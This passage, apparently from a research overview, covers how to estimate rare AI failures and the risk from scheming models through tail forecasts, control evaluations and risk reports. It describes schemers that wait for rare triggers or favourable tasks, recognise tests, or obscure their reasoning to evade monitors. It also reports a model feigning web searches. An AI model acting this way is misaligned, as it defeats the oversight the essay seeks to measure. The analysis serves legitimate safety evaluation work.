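score = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. In terms of the original probabilities, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, which uses two points instead of ten, the factor is two-thirds:

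| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the second value in the test had been 10^−5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03%, about 50 times lower.

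To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the results for larger sets. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest scores.

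| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| The chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the truth in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. That is a clear improvement, but forecasts that are too low a third of the time are not conservative unless someone adds a margin.

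### Cheaper estimates and the choice of inputs

In most of these experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that cost with a technique called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, and sampled answers from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by

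probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 30% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and their average weight is 1 in 10,000. The original model's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.3/10,000, or 3 in 100,000. The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

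Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, producing 7,725 queries. Innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the chance rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They used estimates for a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, since the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. If the queries were split without regard to the original question, almost every question also had rewordings in both groups.

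Any such estimate can be wrong in either direction, and evaluators have to decide which error is worse. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, scored their estimates with a formula that penalises an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. The formula is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and estimators that search for rare failures often return zero because they find none.

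Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. On small models with one, two and four layers, the best estimator depended on this setting. Their new method was the best or close to it when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method could do better when the rule penalized underestimates much more, because it tended to overestimate. A control evaluator who wants an upper limit has reason to prefer the older method. But the task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token, and an estimator that overestimates there may not do so for attacks on a company's safeguards.

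The result also depends on which inputs evaluators sample from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied models that get stuck producing extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open-weight models for both faults, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. They built random prompts from a second language model's vocabulary and kept the 10% that produced the longest answers. They then varied those prompts to find others whose answers were at least as long, and repeated the process until answers reached 20,000 tokens.

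For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, 33.5% of the prompts produced by three rounds reached the limit. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 trials. Plain sampling would have produced about one answer that reached the limit in the same number of trials.

When Eshra and colleagues changed the model that supplied the prompts, the probability of an overlong answer from one NVIDIA model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Both figures can be correct because they apply to different distributions of prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also make no claim about accuracy at probabilities much lower than those they checked by plain sampling.

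OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like deployment by using real inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in those replies.

This "deployment simulation" can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Audits of real traffic have the same limit. Their audit of about 700,000 samples from GPT-5.4's deployment could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 0.003%. A service with 100 million conversations, an invented figure, could contain nearly 3,000 cases of a misbehaviour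 that occurs just below that rate.

### Rare by chance and rare by choice

All these methods estimate a probability for a stated distribution of inputs. The Gumbel-tail method also assumes that the same process produces the ten highest scores in the test and the higher ones in deployment. This is reasonable for accidents, since the same causes can produce both mild and severe ones, but not for deliberate sabotage, because a model can choose when to act.

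A scheming model's harmful act is more like the sabotage, because it is rare by choice. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test run before then could find a smooth tail of ordinary mistakes, and a forecast from that tail would miss the attack.

Suppose a model always attacks when a task contains a certain cue, and one task in a million contains it. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including the cue. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from ordinary mistakes, and if they looked like those in the earlier table, the forecast highest probability across a million tasks would be 6.5%. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those tasks contains the cue, and the model would be certain to attack on that task. Evaluators would need about three million tasks for a 95%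 chance of including the cue, and even then a model that recognised the test might not attack.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem. An unsafe version of the model may attack often, but the original model would almost never attack on tasks without the cue, so the weights shrink the estimate to nearly zero. That estimate is correct for the sampled tasks, but it doesn't measure the risk on tasks with the cue.

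Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. Evaluators would then estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic on an input from this distribution. The estimate might have to cover triggers that no search could find. Wu and Hilton show that such an estimate is possible in principle, using the example of a program that turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

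The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods of this kind, which don't depend on running the model on particular inputs. It describes models that behave well only in training as an especially dangerous case, where searching for bad inputs and training on them might fail. The evidence for these methods is thin so far. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small models, methods that extrapolated from internal activity beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that searched for inputs. A scheming model's trigger is also unlikely to be random the way a hash is, so treating it as random could give a badly wrong estimate.

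### Attacking on every run

Control evaluators can reply that they don't need to know when a model would attack, because the red team attacks on every run. The reply splits the risk on each task into two factors:

P(successful attack) = P(model attacks) × P(attack succeeds | model attacks)

Sampling a model's ordinary behaviour measures the probability that it attacks multiplied by the probability that an attack succeeds. If a model attacked on one task in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of containing an attack. The red team sets the first probability to 1 by attacking on every run, so all 1,000 runs provide evidence about the second. Importance sampling also makes rare events common, but it then applies weights to scale the result back down. Control evaluations omit these weights, which is conservative because the model's actual probability of attacking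 is at most 1.

Having the red team attack on every run therefore addresses the problem of frequency, but a deployed model can still wait for a favourable task. Suppose the safeguards miss every attack on one unusual kind of task, which makes up 1 in 5,000. A red team that attacks on 1,000 random tasks has an 18% chance of encountering one. If it does, it will probably record a single success in 1,000, which looks like bad luck. Attacking on every run is enough only if the red team also looks for the tasks where an attack is most likely to succeed.

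Jones and colleagues describe two errors that evaluators can make when they search for rare behaviour instead of sampling it. They may find cases that are too rare to come up in practice, or they may search in the wrong place and miss the cases that matter. The first error is less of a worry with a scheming model, since the model would look for rare opportunities too. The second is the familiar problem of a weak red team.

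Tail methods might still be useful within a red team's results. If a monitor gives every attack a suspicion score, evaluators could fit a line to the lowest scores among 1,000 attacks and forecast the lowest score among 100,000. A smooth tail is more plausible here if the attacker tries to succeed every time and the scores vary by chance. But the forecast applies only to further attacks of the same kinds, so evaluators would still need to search for new kinds.

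### From the proxy to the workplace

A control evaluation also relies on the proxy environment behaving like the real one. Williams and colleagues measured the error from their proxy by comparing their forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Across three releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

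The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the environment differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the remaining errors came mainly from a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users. In some cases, errors from the environment partly cancelled errors from the choice of conversations, so an accurate forecast does not prove that a proxy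 is faithful.

If a proxy understated the success rate of attacks by a factor of 21, a 1% limit from a control evaluation should have been 21%. Williams and colleagues studied ordinary misbehaviour, so their results don't show that control evaluations have errors this large. But control evaluators would struggle to find out whether theirs did, because a scheming model might make no visible attempt until one succeeds, whereas ordinary misbehaviour happens often enough after release to be measured.

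Tools are the hardest part of a workplace to reproduce in a test. An AI agent may make hundreds of calls to tools whose outputs depend on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools in a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

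A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the extra information. This is encouraging for ordinary work, but Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A red team attacking the system would usually take such a path, so the simulated tools may be least accurate during attacks, when accuracy matters most for a control evaluation.

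### Which way the differences push

A proxy can make the estimate too low or too high:

| Difference | The estimate is too low if | The estimate is too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | the deployed model has tools that open up new routes to harm | the real tools have access limits that the proxy left out |
| Data | real work is messier, so attacks look more like honest mistakes | the red team knew where the valuable files were, and the model would have to find them |
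| Number of users | the extra tasks produce more alarms than staff can read, or a user helps the model | users report harm that the safeguards missed |
| Human attention | reviewers in the test were expecting attacks | real reviewers know the work better than those in the test |

Only an error in the middle column can make an upper limit false.

When a deployment has more users than the test did, human reviewers may not have time to read every alarm. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of honest tasks. In a test with 300 honest tasks, reviewers get about three false alarms and can read them all. In a deployment with 100,000 tasks a day, they get about 1,000 a day. If they have time to read only a random 200 of these, they see a fifth of the alarms, and a catch rate of 20% per attempt falls to 4%. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the model's chance of succeeding before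 it is caught rises from 0.99% to 4.8%, with the same attacks and the same monitor.

Reviewers may also grow less vigilant when nothing happens for months, as Balesni and colleagues warned. Evaluators can allow for this by hiding a few attacks among many honest tasks, but doing so is expensive. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, reviewers would have to check 300,000 tasks to cover the 300 attempts needed for a 1% limit.

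Williams and colleagues offer some evidence of how much outdated proxy data matters. They repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The effect was much smaller than the one Eshra and colleagues found when they changed their source of prompts, probably because WildChat and the OpenAI data both contain real conversations. The comparison covers only chat, and Williams and colleagues say that agents would need a separate check.

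A developer could measure part of the gap by having the red team run some harmless attacks in the real workplace without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 45 out of 50 attacks in the proxy but only 30 out of 50 in the workplace, the evaluators would lower their estimate of the catch rate. They couldn't do this with attacks that might cause real damage, so estimates for the most serious routes to harm would still depend on the proxy.

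### When a new model arrives

Developers replace their models every few months, so they will often want to reuse a result from an earlier model. For ordinary misbehaviour, the earlier model's rate is a reasonable guess but a poor upper limit. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Even so, their simulation was not clearly more accurate than a forecast that the rates would stay the same.

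The rates also do not move steadily in one direction from model to model. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a count from GPT-5 could not have put a useful limit on its rate.

A control evaluation depends less on a model's habits, because the red team attacks regardless of what the model would normally do. Its limit on the attack success rate still holds for a new model if the new model's best attack is no more likely to succeed than the red team's was, the safeguards work as well on the new model as on the old one, and the workplace is the same. A developer might be able to show this when it replaces a model with a smaller, cheaper one. It might also be able to show it for a slightly better model, if the original red team was far stronger than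 it had to be to match the old model.

If the new model is stronger than the one tested, an attack that got past the safeguards in the test will probably work again as long as the safeguards haven't changed, since a stronger model should be able to do what a weaker one did. Attacks that failed may now work too. The old success rate is therefore a rough minimum for the new model, and the old upper limit no longer holds.

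A new model can also be harder to catch without being better at attacking, for example because it knows more about the safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, which would weaken any monitor that reads their reasoning. Comparing the two models' scores on difficult tasks would not reveal this, so evaluators also need to remeasure the catch rate.

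| What changes | What happens to the old result |
|---|---|
| A weaker model takes over, with the same tools and safeguards | The limit holds if tests confirm that the model is worse at attacking and no harder to catch |
| A stronger model takes over | The red team must attack again |
| The same model gets new tools | The red team must test the routes that the tools open up |
| The developer changes a monitor or cuts review staff | Evaluators must measure the success and catch rates again |
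| The number of users grows | The limit for one attempt may hold, but evaluators must recalculate the risk for the deployment and check that staff can keep up |

Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts held up reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but they similarly caution that this is no evidence the method would still work after a sudden change in the tools a model can use.

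Confirming that a limit still holds for a new model takes as many trials as establishing it did. If the new model's attacks succeed 1% of the time, 60 attempts have a 55% chance of producing no successes. Sixty attempts without a success support a limit of only about 5%, and supporting a 1% limit takes 300, as it did originally. A short retest is better at detecting that the old limit is now far too low, since a model whose attacks succeed 10% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 60 attempts.

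## How does the estimate enter an overall risk figure and a decision?

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs the overall risk, which depends on what kind of model it has as well as on how often attacks succeed. Analysts can list kinds of model that don't overlap, such as honest models, schemers that are bad at attacking and schemers that are good at it. They then calculate each kind's contribution and add up the results:

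overall risk = sum over kinds of [P(model is of that kind) × P(catastrophe | that kind, with the stated safeguards)]

In the simplest case, a model is either honest or scheming. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 10% chance of scheming and that the conditional estimate, the chance of catastrophe if it is scheming, is 1%. If an honest model never causes a catastrophe, the overall risk is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%.

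An honest model might cause a catastrophe by accident or by helping a malicious user, and a thief might misuse stolen weights. A control evaluation doesn't measure the risk from these causes. If they added 0.5 percentage points to a 0.1% risk from scheming, the total would be 0.6%. Halving the success rate of a scheming model's attacks would then lower the total only to 0.55%.

Analysts also need to check whether the numbers they multiply are upper limits or best estimates. If the 1% chance of catastrophe given scheming is a 95% upper limit and the 10% chance of scheming is a best guess, the product is neither a bound nor a best estimate. To get a bound, they need an upper limit on the chance of scheming too. The most cautious choice is 100%, which puts the upper limit on the risk from scheming at 1%.

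### Weak schemers and strong ones

Multiplying the two factors gives the right answer only if both describe the same models. Suppose the 10% chance of scheming consists of an 8% chance of a weak schemer and a 2% chance of a strong one:

| Kind of model | Chance | Catastrophe, given that kind | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak schemer | 8% | 0.2% | 0.016% |
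| Strong schemer | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.416% |

A red team that imitates only the weak schemer will report a success rate of 0.2%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of scheming gives a risk of 0.02%, about a twentieth of the true figure, because the strong schemer accounts for 96% of the risk despite being only a fifth of the chance of scheming. A red team that imitates the strong schemer will report a success rate of 20%, which gives a risk of 2%. This is nearly five times too high, but it is a valid upper limit.

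The 0.02% figure is calculated as if the factors were independent, with every kind of scheming model having the same chance of success. The factors are probably related, because the skills that help a model hide its aims also help it get past a monitor.

Tests of a model's motives can increase the error. Suppose a test exposes 90% of weak schemers and 10% of strong ones, and never flags an honest model. If the model passes, its chance of scheming falls from 10% to 2.8%. But a schemer that passes is probably a strong one, so the risk falls only from 0.42% to 0.39%. An analyst who multiplied 2.8% by 4.2%, the average success rate across all schemers, would get 0.12%.

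Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes one remedy, a Bayesian network, which specifies how the probability of each event depends on others. In this example, the model's ability would affect both its chance of passing the motives test and its chance of a successful attack. However, large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for all the links.

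Choosing between safeguards requires less information. If a new monitor halves the success rate of every kind of schemer, it halves the risk from scheming, whatever the chance of scheming is. But if it halves only the weak schemer's success rate, the total risk falls from 0.416% to 0.408%, which hardly justifies adding the monitor.

### Pricing an event without precedent

Engineers, forecasters and insurers have other ways to quantify the risk of disasters that have never happened. The oldest one now applied to AI is probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries developed in the mid-twentieth century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The analysts started from events such as a loss of coolant and mapped what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They also worked backwards from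 an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They could then assign a probability to each step and combine the probabilities.

This method requires analysts to know most of the ways a system can fail, which they don't for an AI model working in an open-ended environment. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it by having assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a set of coarse bands covering orders of magnitude rather than a precise probability.

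Murray and colleagues rely more on structured expert judgement. For cyberattacks, their model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To take invented figures, 10 attackers making 20 attempts each, with a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, would give an expected loss of $100 million a year. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and multiplies them to estimate how likely the loss is to exceed any given amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check the results against.

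Forecasting panels estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. In September their median probability for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A panel of human experts had given 0.3% and 2% on a similar question. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A scheming model might have reasons to deliberately skew its forecast, although taking the median limits how much one model could move the result.

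Human panels have differed far more. According to the Irish Times article *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population by 2100 at 2.1%. The first question covers an extra hundred years but requires a much higher death toll, so the difference in wording can't easily explain the gap.

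Forecasters normally earn trust by making predictions with deadlines and waiting to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this is unsatisfactory when the prediction is human extinction. He suggests that we might learn something about larger losses by observing smaller ones. This is more plausible for accidents than for scheming, because a model that is waiting for one good opportunity may cause no small losses first.

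Insurers offer a different precedent. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Insurers must estimate each year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks, such as one with a car bomb containing radioactive material. Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Like a control evaluation, this exercise gives a conditional figure, because it estimates the loss if the bomb goes off but not how likely that is.

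No insurance premium yet gives a market price for an AI catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. It would pay the same for a $60 million loss as for a $60 billion one, so the premium contains almost no information about catastrophes. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover an AI catastrophe.

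| Method | What it estimates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How likely each path from a hazard to harm is | Maps of how a system can fail, with data where available |
| Structured expert judgement | Frequency, success rate and damage in chosen scenarios | Experts' ranges for each input |
| Forecasting panels | The chance of a catastrophe by a certain date | Forecasters' judgement and their record on other questions |
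| Terrorism insurance exercise | An insurer's loss if a stated attack happens | The insurer's policies in the affected area |
| Control evaluation | The chance that a scheming model succeeds against stated safeguards | Counted attacks |

A control evaluation adds an estimate based on repeated trials. In a calculation like that of Murray and colleagues, it could replace the experts' guess at the chance that an attempt succeeds. The estimate also changes with the developer's choices. A forecast of 0.47% covers every developer and every way AI could cause the catastrophe, so it can't show whether one company should add a second monitor. The developer still needs the other methods to estimate how likely scheming is and how often an undetected success in the test would lead to a real catastrophe.

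### One per cent, twenty times

A limit that sounds strict for one deployment can be loose for a series of them. If each of 20 independent deployments has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

A developer that deployed five models a year would reach this total in four years. Five such developers together would pass it within a year.

As with repeated attempts, adding the deployments' individual risks gives an upper limit on the total, here 20%, which is higher than the figure for independent failures. If one shared flaw made all the deployments fail together or not at all, the total would be only 1%. Deployments by one company probably lie somewhere in between, since successive models often have similar safeguards and a blind spot in one may carry over to the next.

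To keep the total risk over 20 deployments to about 1%, each deployment can have a risk of at most 0.05%. The highest conditional estimate that meets this limit depends on the chance of scheming. The table excludes other causes of catastrophe and assumes that the safeguards catch 20% of attempts, the developer stops the deployment at the first catch, and the red team never succeeds in its trials.

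| Chance that the model is scheming | Highest allowable conditional estimate | Independent red-team attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 300 |
| 10% | 0.5% | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 15,000 |

People who disagree about the likelihood of scheming will therefore differ by a factor of fifty on how much testing is enough, even if they accept the same overall risk limit and the same test results.

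### Who decides what is tolerable

The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes Beth Barnes, who heads METR, as expecting the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner does not justify "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation. If that limit applies to the total risk across deployments, 20 deployments at 1% each would far exceed it.

Some prominent estimates of the actual risk, as opposed to the acceptable risk, are already higher than that. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable". Hinton added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

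Critics of such estimates may tolerate no more risk than their proponents do. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, accepts that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, but disputes that anyone has good grounds for the number.

British safety regulation often requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" instead of setting a single limit. The responsible organisation must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend this principle for AI. They note that an existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of one would make the calculated risk infinite.

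The principle only partly solves that problem. If the harm counted as infinite, no cost of reducing its probability could be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Someone still has to give the catastrophe a finite weight, however large. A control evaluation helps estimate the reduction in probability by measuring how much an extra safeguard lowers the rate at which attacks succeed.

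Who should make the decision is also unsettled. In the approach Feakins and colleagues describe, regulators, users and developers all have a say in how much remaining risk to tolerate, but a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. If the developer is the risk owner, it gets much of the profit while the public bears most of the danger. Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes this complaint in The Irish Times, comparing AI executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis.

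Touzet and colleagues outline an alternative in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. They found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees about certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't currently offer strong guarantees of that kind because they can't prove much about how their models will behave.

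On a stricter view, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, some risks call for prohibition whatever their probability. Someone who holds this view about a certain use of AI wouldn't approve it even if a control evaluation produced a low figure.

### False precision

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* describes extinction forecasts as vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification". Its authors support numerical forecasts in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object that extinction forecasts, unlike most forecasts people encounter, do not come from a validated method. A government that restricts people's freedom based on a probability should be able to explain where the probability came from.

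*We’re all going to die?* draws on an old distinction between risk, where past cases show how often something happens, and uncertainty, where there are no cases to count. The essay objects that putting a percentage on an uncertainty creates "an illusion of precision", but accepts such percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence.

Red teams can base the conditional estimate on a count of successful attacks, and another team with the same access can repeat the test. Nobody has comparable data on how often advanced models scheme. If estimates of the chance of scheming range from 1% to 50%, a conditional estimate of 1% gives an overall risk from scheming between 0.01% and 0.5%. A developer that published only the 0.1% from the simple case would hide this range. It could avoid most of the false precision by publishing the conditional estimate separately and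 letting readers supply their own estimate of the chance of scheming.

The conditional estimate depends partly on a count and partly on judgements about how strong the red team is and how realistic the test environment is. Breakthrough Journal urges close examination of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe, and a control estimate needs the same scrutiny.

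Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates make disagreements easier to locate and errors easier to find. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, analysts know that something is wrong. A prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for frequent harms such as ordinary cybercrime, but a weak one for rare catastrophes. If one analyst puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 1%, a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the first view and 99% on the second, so it provides almost no evidence about who is right. For a control evaluation, the useful checks are on the parts that people can observe, such as whether reviewers catch staged attacks as often in the workplace as they did in the test.

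### Safety on paper

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, think that safety cases for advanced AI could become paper safety. They credit the researchers' testing methods with significant rigour and don't accuse them of intending this outcome, but they worry that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. The developer finishes the model, tests it, finds no unacceptable problem and argues that it is safe to release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout design, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence.

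Control evaluations that come at the end can be criticized for having no influence on the deployment decision. A company that has announced a release date before its red team starts will find it hard to act on a bad result. If the red team starts earlier, its successes can still affect which tools the model gets and what work it does. The developer can also state beforehand which result would stop the deployment, because the test can't influence that decision if no result would stop it.

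Feakins and colleagues want developers to record hazards throughout a system's life, along with what they did about each one and what risk remained. These records would show whether a control evaluation had changed anything. Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers have no well-understood design to argue from, so they must rely more on testing, even though it is weaker evidence.

### Arguing for safety or reporting the risk

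Feakins and colleagues also cite Ryan Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research. Greenblatt writes that having to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, making them worse at finding out whether it is safe. He thinks the company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and that it would press the writers to make the case look as good as possible.

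Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a risk report than a safety case. The report would collect the significant evidence for and against danger, including past incidents and employees' views, and describe the risks that the evidence can't rule out. Qualified outsiders without a financial interest would review it. A developer might report in a safety case that 300 attacks failed, but in a risk report it would also have to describe the attacks that worked before the last round of repairs and any ideas the red team had no time to try.

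Greenblatt thinks it plausible that developers should write a safety case, put it in the risk report and let others criticise it there. Feakins and colleagues overstate his position when they summarise him as saying that safety cases are not useful. They also want developers to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so the two proposals are closer than their summary suggests.

The main objection to risk reports, which Greenblatt raises himself, is that they don't require companies to prove safety. Evidence about scheming will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. A lack of evidence would count against deployment if companies had to prove safety, but it can sound reassuring if they only have to report risks. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad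 ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action.

Other people question how much the format matters. One reader who replied on Redwood Research's blog doubts that calling the document a risk report would make its authors more willing to write about extreme dangers. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* mentions that safety cases might also help scientists and policymakers work together. A commenter on a copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that the situation would be quite different if someone evaluated the safety cases and could restrict a company's research when safety was in doubt. Such an evaluator could reject a control estimate because the red team was too weak, and require the developer to rerun the test before going ahead.

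## What have developers and reviewers reported, and how did 2026 test it?

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published a series of reports on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against its wishes. The reports combine tests, monitoring records and staff judgement, and they state the risk in words:

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
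|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff use | Low |

The first rating is in a pilot report by Anthropic (2025). The second is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* and *Risk Report* (2026), and the third is in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). When the rating rose in August, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

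The four ratings cover slightly different risks. The pilot examined nine pathways to catastrophe and the February report eight. The April update examined six, leaving out those that depend on outside customers because few such customers had access to the model. The August report went back to eight. The February report also counted a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April and August reports exclude them. Excluding these mistakes can't raise a rating, so it doesn't explain why the rating went up.

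### No published probability

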